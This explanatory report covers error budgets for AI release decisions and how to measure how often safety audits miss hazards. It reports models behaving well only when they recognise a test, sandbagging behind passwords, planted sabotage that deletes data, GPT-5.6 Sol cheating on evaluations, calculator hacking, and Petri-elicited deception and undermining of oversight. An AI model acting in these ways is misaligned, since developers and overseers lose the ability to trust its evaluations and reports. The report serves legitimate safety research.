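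Experiments tested continual validation on two agents, one that judges whether two drug products are equivalent and one that decides whether to launch a product feature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the experiment was repeated 20 times. Continual validation kept false-positive rates to at most 4.5% for the drug agent and 4.4% for the launch agent, compared with 9.8% and 18.3% without it. Agents with it detected real effects 82% and 96% as often, respectively, as agents that always chose the best valid update. In one run, the model proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and the final version's false-positive rate was 4.3%.

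Wu and colleagues take their system's name from a hypothetical program, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test. Their program proposes a change, then freezes it and reserves a share of the error budget before seeing any test results. It compares the changed version with the current one on fresh data and adopts the change only if the test supports an improvement. The chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the score is at most δ. If the scoring method stays the same throughout, the program's true score never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

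The guarantee holds only if the program cannot change the test, the test data or the record of how much budget it has spent, though it may rewrite its code or training procedure. An interrupted attempt still counts, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

The budget's benefit in the experiments depended on what it was compared with. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a program that adopted any change that looked better on eight test cases made at least one mistake in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted program made none, but used about nine times as many evaluations. A program that applied a plain 5% test to each change, with no budget, also made none and used slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted one. In a second set of simulations, the plain test made a mistake in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs and the budgeted program in 0.15% to 0.20%. Nearly all of that difference came from changes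 that had no effect, and the budgeted program finished with lower scores because it rejected more of the useful changes.

TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), allows more mistakes in return for more progress. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, and its tests become more lenient as the number of accepted updates grows. In the paper's experiments, AI agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds on question-answering and coding benchmarks. When any update with a higher validation score was accepted, 45.59% of accepted updates failed to improve true performance, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The guarantee is much looser, allowing an expected share of up to 30% and counting an update as bad only if it lowers performance by at least ten percentage points.

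Gao and colleagues also tried two tests based on the work of Wu and colleagues, which limit the chance of any mistake over the whole run. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all runs. Each validation set had only 200 examples, so these strict tests rarely had enough evidence to accept an update.

A limit on the share makes sense when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but it would offer little protection against a catastrophic hazard. If every series of 50 releases contained exactly one hazardous version, the share would be 2%, well within TRUST's limit, while lifetime error would be 100%.

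### What a stricter test costs

If trials are easy to run, a lifetime limit doesn't have to block progress. Suppose a version counts as hazardous when its failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, and the developer releases it only after a run with no failures. The number of independent trials needed is ln(δᵣ)/ln(0.999), the exact form of the rule of three.

| How the developer uses 5% | Largest chance that a hazardous version passes | Clean trials needed |
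|---|---|---|
| 5% for every release, no budget | 5% | 2,995 |
| Equal shares over 50 releases | 0.1% | 6,905 |
| Equal shares over 1,000 releases | 0.005% | 9,899 |
| Shrinking shares, at the 50th release | 0.002% | 10,835 |

Dividing the budget among 50 releases makes each test 50 times as strict but only 2.3 times as long, because a test's length depends on the logarithm of its share of the budget. Each further tenfold reduction in that share adds about 2,300 trials. By comparison, lowering the failure rate that counts as hazardous from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 makes every test ten times as long.

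The longer test also fails more harmless versions. A version that fails once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the limit, would pass 2,995 trials without a failure 74% of the time, but 6,905 trials only 50% of the time. The developer can fix this by running more trials and tolerating a few failures. With about 13,100 trials and up to three failures allowed, a hazardous version still passes at most 0.1% of the time, and the harmless one passes 96% of the time. At the 5% level, about 6,300 trials with two failures allowed would pass the harmless version about as often, so the budget still only roughly doubles the number of trials.

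That adds little expense for automated prompts but more for studies with human participants, though the sample size grows by a similar ratio. A study that needs 100 novices in each group to clear a harmless model 80% of the time at the 5% level would need about 250 in each group at the 0.1% level.

Good design can cut the number of simulated studies by more than the error budget adds. Sun and colleagues run each new version on the same simulated studies as the standard analysis, so they only have to measure where the two disagree. In one of their calculations, a version that adds no false positives needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario instead of 28,008.

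### When the test itself is wrong

These calculations assume a calibrated test. Suppose instead that a hazardous version has a 2% chance of passing because the test is invalid, for instance because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well throughout. Running more trials wouldn't reduce that 2%. If all 50 versions were hazardous and these failures were independent, lifetime error would be at least 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, however the developer divided δ.

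The budget still helps a little in this case. With a 5% limit at every release and no budget, lifetime error could reach 97%. With equal shares of 0.1%, it could reach 65%, or 64% with unlimited trials, though the developer budgeted for only 5%.

The assumption that every version is hazardous is the worst case. If only 2% of versions were hazardous, invalid tests would produce a lifetime error of about 2%, while sampling error at 0.1% per test would contribute about 0.1%. Invalid tests would also produce a lifetime error of only 2% if a single flaw affected either all 50 assessments or none. In each case, invalid tests contribute more error than the budget was designed to remove.

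Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general problem. A risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe *X* on the assumption that the argument behind the estimate, *A*, is sound. The probability that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This correction hardly matters when the estimated risk is 10%, but when the estimate is very small, it can make up almost all of the total risk.

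A release's 0.1% share of the error budget is the chance that a hazardous version passes, assuming the assessment is valid. If the assessment has a 2% chance of being invalid, and an invalid assessment always passes the version, the overall chance is 0.001 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.02, or about 2.1%. If the limit were 5%, the same possible flaw would raise the chance only from 5% to about 6.9%. Dividing the budget makes the stated error so small that, in this example, the chance of a flaw is about 20 times as large.

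A safety assessment can easily have a 2% chance of being invalid. It may assume that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model didn't recognise the test, that the tasks represent a real attack, and that the safeguards work as well in use as in testing. If each assumption is 99.5% likely to hold, independently of the others, there is a 2% chance that at least one is false. A false assumption doesn't always let a hazardous version through, but 99.5% is very high confidence that a model didn't recognise a test.

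Ord and colleagues give some evidence on how often careful arguments fail. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions cover only the flaws that someone noticed and thought serious, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. A safety analysis put the chance that it would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated limit. After the accelerator had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of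 safety, although nobody could have observed a world that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so this flaw had not hidden a danger, but the experts who approved the accelerator had missed it.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the reasoning behind an extremely low risk estimate raises the total, because almost any other value is higher. This holds even though unknown flaws could also make the risk smaller. The same applies to a share of 0.1%.

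A second, independent argument can lower the total. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues' main test case, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. They also argued that stable black holes made in the collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if they shed electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. And if such black holes could quickly consume the Earth, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have. The later arguments still provide some protection if the first is wrong. If a developer had two methods, each with an independent 2% chance of being invalid, there would be a 0.04% chance that both were invalid. The floor over 50 hazardous releases would fall from 64% to 2%. Methods that share weaknesses would reduce it less.

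A developer can also make fewer release decisions. With a 2% floor, ten hazardous releases give a lifetime error of 18% instead of 64%. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) sets a budget for the expected number of harmful updates and treats the timing of updates as part of it. This also limits lifetime error, since the chance of at least one harmful update can't exceed the expected number. In its model, the best interval between updates is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so if improvements become twice as hard to distinguish from noise, the best interval becomes four times as long.

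### Can catastrophic hazards meet the conditions?

Sun and colleagues can calibrate their test because they simulate studies with a known answer. A developer can do part of this for misuse, since it can write harmful requests that it knows the model should refuse. It can't as easily simulate whether the model's advice on a weapon would work.

The theorem also covers only the tested scenarios. On 690 other scenarios for the drug-equivalence agent, the deployed versions stayed within 5% in at least 666 and reached 5.8% at worst. This is reassuring for drug studies, because nobody designs them to fool the agent. But someone who wants help with a weapon will look for scenarios the developer left out, where the failure rate could be far higher than in the test.

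The proof explicitly assumes that a version can't tell a simulated study from a real one, and that assumption fails for deception. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned being tested far more often in test cases than in real ones. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass continual validation every time, whatever share of the error budget the developer assigned.

Wu and colleagues' method requires a fixed score. That score is an average, and they point out that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. For example, a new version might refuse 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99.5% and still be more dangerous, because the few harmful answers it gives are good enough to use. A score could penalize such answers heavily, but the test would then need enough trials to find them. Developers also have to replace tests once models get nearly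 perfect scores. Wu and colleagues say that any change to the evaluation target needs a new justification, so a budget spanning several generations of tests would rest on several justifications.

A protected evaluator is a strong assumption for capable models too. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's coding tasks by obtaining information that the evaluation depended on keeping secret, without rewriting the evaluator.

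Fresh data are easiest to get for automated refusal tests. Studies with experts or novices are slow, and the same people can't be given the same tasks again because they will have learned from the first attempt. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer reuses a benchmark instead, the budget must also cover every sequence of earlier verdicts that could have shaped the new version. TRUST, by Gao and colleagues, permits reuse by assuming that the resulting bias stays below a chosen size, but they don't have a way to determine that size from data.

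Expert verdicts have no calibrated error rate to compare with a release's share of the error budget. A company that released 31 versions a year, as OpenAI's pace in late 2026 would imply, and wanted to keep its total chance of error to 1% a year would have to allow about 0.03% per release. A panel deciding whether a model falls short of the CB-2 weapons threshold cannot show that its chance of error is 0.03% rather than 3%. The developer could still write 0.03% in its policy, but that would not change how the panel decides.

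### Harms that are frequent enough to count

An error budget can work for a harm that occurs often in ordinary use, if a log or a quick check shows whether it happened. Examples include a filter that blocks harmless questions, a coding agent that deletes files outside its assigned folder, and medical software that misses blocked blood vessels. Calculator hacking, the false web searches that appeared with GPT-5.1, was also common enough. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, about 35 per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain at least one case 97% of the time. Each release brings plenty of new conversations to check.

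*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to run such a budget on live traffic with little human checking. The method, DISCERN, runs the old and new models on the same inputs and measures how often they disagree. When they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can change the error rate. An update that changes 0.5% of the answers can therefore raise the error rate by at most half a percentage point. If that is within the tolerance, nobody needs to check any answers. Otherwise, people check only a sample of the disagreements.

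In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any checked answers. When checking was necessary, it took a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 for a method that sampled all the traffic. The error estimates were wrong in 0.02% of cases, below the allowed 5%. One budget can cover an unlimited series of updates, and the operator can look at the results at any time without invalidating them. The budget limits only wrong verdicts, so losses within the tolerance can still build up unless the developer also keeps a fixed reference.

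These models were mostly small classifiers, and the language models among them had at most 1.4 billion parameters and were used for classification. Balachandran makes no claim about open-ended answers that a judge has to score, which make up most of what a chatbot produces. The filters around a frontier model are a better fit because each one classifies messages as ones to block or allow.

Even for a filter, the guarantee depends on which errors the developer counts. Suppose an updated filter disagrees with the old one on 0.1% of all messages. Its overall error rate can't have risen by more than 0.1 percentage points, which usefully limits how many harmless questions it newly blocks. But if one message in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons help, the updated filter could miss every attempt the old one caught. To limit missed attempts, the developer would need a separate test on such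 attempts alone, and even a clean result would be reliable only if the test examples resembled what attackers actually send.

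## Can the miss rate of safety evaluations be measured?

A developer has to know how often its assessments miss a hazard before it can estimate its lifetime error or divide up an error budget. Researchers can try to measure this by training a model to have a known hazard and seeing whether auditors notice it. They can also predict how often a behaviour will occur in use and check the prediction, or review hazards discovered after a model passed.

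### Planting a known hazard

The most direct way to measure the miss rate is to plant a hazard in a model, because whoever planted it knows what the evaluation should find. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this from anyone who asked. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

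A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can take the auditors' place and start afresh as often as needed. One agent investigated the same model by talking to it, searching its training data and inspecting its internal workings. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop this agent, so these scores may be unrepresentative. Another agent wrote tests for a given planted behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious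 transcripts it produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 test models from copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, with one model for each combination. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

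With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering as a chatbot, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate. One made models more willing to admit faults, but they also admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

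The agent's success rate depended about as much on how the hazard was planted as on the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned it from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

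Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless one. Two other games included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. In 160 person-hours, the opposing team caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

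In a second phase, the team could also train the models. It found the underperforming model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, but sometimes improved the harmless ones too. A developer could therefore make this training a routine part of elicitation, without having to decide which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on their own.

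In the test closest to a real release assessment, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, but had not learned to hide it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher used its results to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

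The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the saboteurs did not stand out in the averages because even the harmless variants misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. A developer that read only the summary report would have missed the other two saboteurs.

### What a handful of planted cases can show

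If an audit finds 8 of 10 planted hazards, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%. An audit with 44% sensitivity would find eight or more of the ten about 2.5% of the time, and one with 97% sensitivity would find eight or fewer about as rarely.

If each of 50 independent releases has a 2% chance of being hazardous, a sensitivity of 97% gives a lifetime error of 3%, and a sensitivity of 44% gives 43%. The same calculation for the audits above gives even wider intervals.

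| Audit | Planted hazards found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent that holds probing conversations | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Overt sabotage, human with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Overt sabotage, automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Sandbagging, before the team could train the models | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (five in a trial game and five in the final one) and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

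A calibrated test needs a lower limit on sensitivity, and the formula for clean prompts gives the number of planted cases required. If an audit finds all 29 planted hazards, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 90%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Showing at least 99% sensitivity with the same confidence takes 299 planted hazards and no misses.

Repeating an audit doesn't increase the number of hazards it is tested on. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 investigations for each set of tools, which shows quite precisely how often the agent finds those 14 behaviours. But a developer wants to know how often it would find other behaviours, and for that the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 896. If an audit reliably found 7 of the 14 and never found the others, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on new behaviours would run from 23% to 77%.

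Planting a flaw in simulated data takes far fewer resources than planting one in a model. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model has an advantage on the public form of a benchmark. In simulations with 200 source questions and a planted ten-point advantage, its strict decision rule detected the advantage in 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. A clean verdict from that audit would therefore have been almost no evidence that a model lacked an advantage of that size. These results prompted a larger audit.

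### Do planted hazards resemble real ones?

Planted hazards may be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on one narrow subject leaves readable traces in its internal activity, which help auditing agents work out what the training was for. A flaw that emerges from a whole training run, as the sycophancy of the updated GPT-4o did, may leave fainter traces. The same paper recommends checking that a planted model's internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

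The auditors in these games also knew that something might be hidden, and in the sabotage and sandbagging games they knew what kind of problem to look for. Auditors checking a model before release have to look for every kind of hazard, and usually the model has none. They then have to persuade the company to act on what they find, which the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o failed to do.

Other features make planted hazards harder to find than real ones. Real flaws often show up in ordinary answers, and the agent in AuditBench reliably found flattery and self-promotion by talking to the models. The models confessed readily until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. In the sandbagging game, a team chose the models' odd habits to confuse the auditors. A model that decides on its own to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist elicitation more cleverly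 than a password-locked model.

Nobody knows whether detection rates on planted hazards overstate or understate those on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best imitates a future model, and they advise testing audits against models trained in many ways. The gap between 22.2% and 51.3% arose with the same behaviours in the same base model, so it shows the uncertainty better than a confidence interval from any one method.

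This approach suits harmful tendencies that researchers can describe well enough to train into a model, and abilities that a model hides on tests with clear answers. It can't measure the miss rate for hazards that no one has thought of. It also can't show whether a biology test measures the skills an attacker would need, because a model can hide its ability on an irrelevant test too.

A detection rate measured on one version is weak evidence about the next. The main results in AuditBench come from one base model, and a more capable version may conceal more or recognise more often that it is being audited. Evaluators can address this by planting the same hazards in a copy of each new version and repeating the audit, which AI auditors make practical. If the rate stayed stable over several generations, that would be some reason to rely on it for the next, though a weaker one after a jump in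 capability.

### Predicting a rate and then checking it

Evaluations can also miss a hazard that is too rare to appear during testing but common enough to occur when a deployed model answers billions of queries a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording whether one answer did. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 1,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a single attempt will almost certainly produce a harmless answer. Such small probabilities add up over many queries.

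Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so the method estimates how bad the worst query will be among many more than the developer has tested. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ follows an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

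Jones and colleagues fit a line with parameters *a* and *b* to the ten highest test scores and extend it. From 1,000 test queries, they can then estimate the elicitation probability that only 1 query in 100,000 would exceed.

To check the forecasts, they had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared small samples with much larger ones. The table gives the typical factor by which a forecast was wrong, both for their method and for a simpler one that assumes a log-normal distribution.

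| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 300 |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which suggests that a minority were off by much more than a factor of 50. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, it came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

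An estimate of a risk to within a factor of ten or twenty is more useful than a clean result that misses it, but it doesn't make the test calibrated. The forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, whereas an upper limit at the usual 95% confidence should be too low no more than 5% of the time. A developer would therefore have to add a safety margin, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

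Newer methods focus on measuring the probability of a rare event for a single prompt. A tester may need around a million ordinary samples to measure an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model at intervals while it writes many answers and sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in the event. The method copies the likelier answers and drops some of the others, then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in the event.

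Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, however they sort the answers. A single estimate can still be far off. Ordinary sampling is also right on average, but with 1,000 samples of a 1 in 100,000 event, the estimate is zero 99% of the time and far too high otherwise. Sorting the answers well reduces this scatter, and Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates on several safety tasks.

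*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular token, or piece of text. The models have one to four layers, and the probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model that might pose a catastrophic hazard.

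In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. They suggest combining precise estimates like theirs for a few prompts with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. The combination would still depend on choosing the right prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt, and a more precise estimate for one prompt doesn't make those assumptions true.

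OpenAI's replay method addresses part of this problem by taking its prompts from real conversations. Most of its forecasts were accurate to within a factor of two to five. They were more accurate than forecasts of rare weapons answers, as expected, because the behaviours they covered were common enough to count.

A developer can estimate a miss rate by comparing its forecasts with the rates after release, provided it says in advance which rate would be unacceptable. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, the model would have wrongly passed, because the forecast was 1.7 and the actual rate was 35.2. It would have passed even with the forecast multiplied by five as a safety margin. Tracking 20 behaviours over ten releases would give 200 such checks, although a single fault in the test setup could spoil many forecasts for the same release.

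Forecasts of the rarest harms can't be checked in the same way. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most half a million queries, because finding the true rate over billions would cost too much. A developer also can't compare a forecast with the real rate of successful weapons help if it doesn't recognise the successes in its logs. It could therefore show that the method works for common faults, but would have to assume that it works equally well far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

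Each new version needs its own forecast, since the method measures that version's answers. The record of past errors might carry over, but OpenAI says it has corrected the fault it thinks caused its worst error, so that record comes partly from a method it no longer uses. The size of the errors could also change if the next version detects more often that it is in a simulation.

### Counting hazards found after release

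Hazards discovered after a model passes its evaluations are real, so there is no need to check whether they are realistic. But they are not enough to calculate the evaluations' sensitivity, because the count leaves out hazards that nobody has found. Suppose a developer caught six hazards before release and learned of two afterwards. The sensitivity seems to be 6/8, or 75%. If only half of the missed hazards ever come to light, the developer missed four, and the sensitivity is 60%. If only one in ten does, the developer missed 20, and the sensitivity is 23%.

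*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same correction for audits that add the failures they uncover to those already known. If an audit finds each failure with a known probability, dividing the number found by that probability gives an estimate of the total. If the probability is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the systems are. In the paper's toy model, true alignment falls from 90% to 48% as the model grows, but the audited alignment would stay roughly constant if the detection rate fell at a matching pace.

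Two independent searches can help estimate the detection rate. If one team finds eight hazards in a released version, another finds six, and three are on both lists, the second team found three of the first team's eight. If it found the same fraction of all the hazards, its six are three-eighths of the total, which is 16. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. This estimate of the total is too low if some hazards are harder to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. It also leaves out any hazard that neither team could ever find.

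Reports are also uneven, because people complain about common faults while successful attackers keep quiet. A developer that searches its logs and publishes the results will seem to miss more hazards than one that doesn't look. Recent versions seem safer than old ones because there has been less time for their faults to become public. If a constant share of the remaining missed hazards comes to light each week, and half are known within six months, only about 5% are known within two weeks, which was roughly the gap between OpenAI's model releases in late 2026.

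Deliberate searches after release make the record less dependent on complaints. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program whose AI agents tested 14 frontier models from 111 starting instructions and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. These findings don't show that each model's safety assessment had missed a hazard. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, for example, it looked for the most concerning things they might do if given the opportunity, and did not try to estimate how likely such behavior was in real use. Someone still has to decide which findings are hazards that the assessment was meant to detect, and companies and outsiders may disagree, as they did over Fable 5.

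Even a complete record would describe old assessments. Developers usually add a test for a hazard once they know about it, so later versions face a different assessment from the one that missed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. A past miss rate is therefore probably too high for the same hazard and may be too low for a new one. To learn how much its tests have improved, a developer can run the new ones on old versions whose hazards are now known. It should leave out the hazards that inspired those tests, because finding them again is only weak evidence of improvement.
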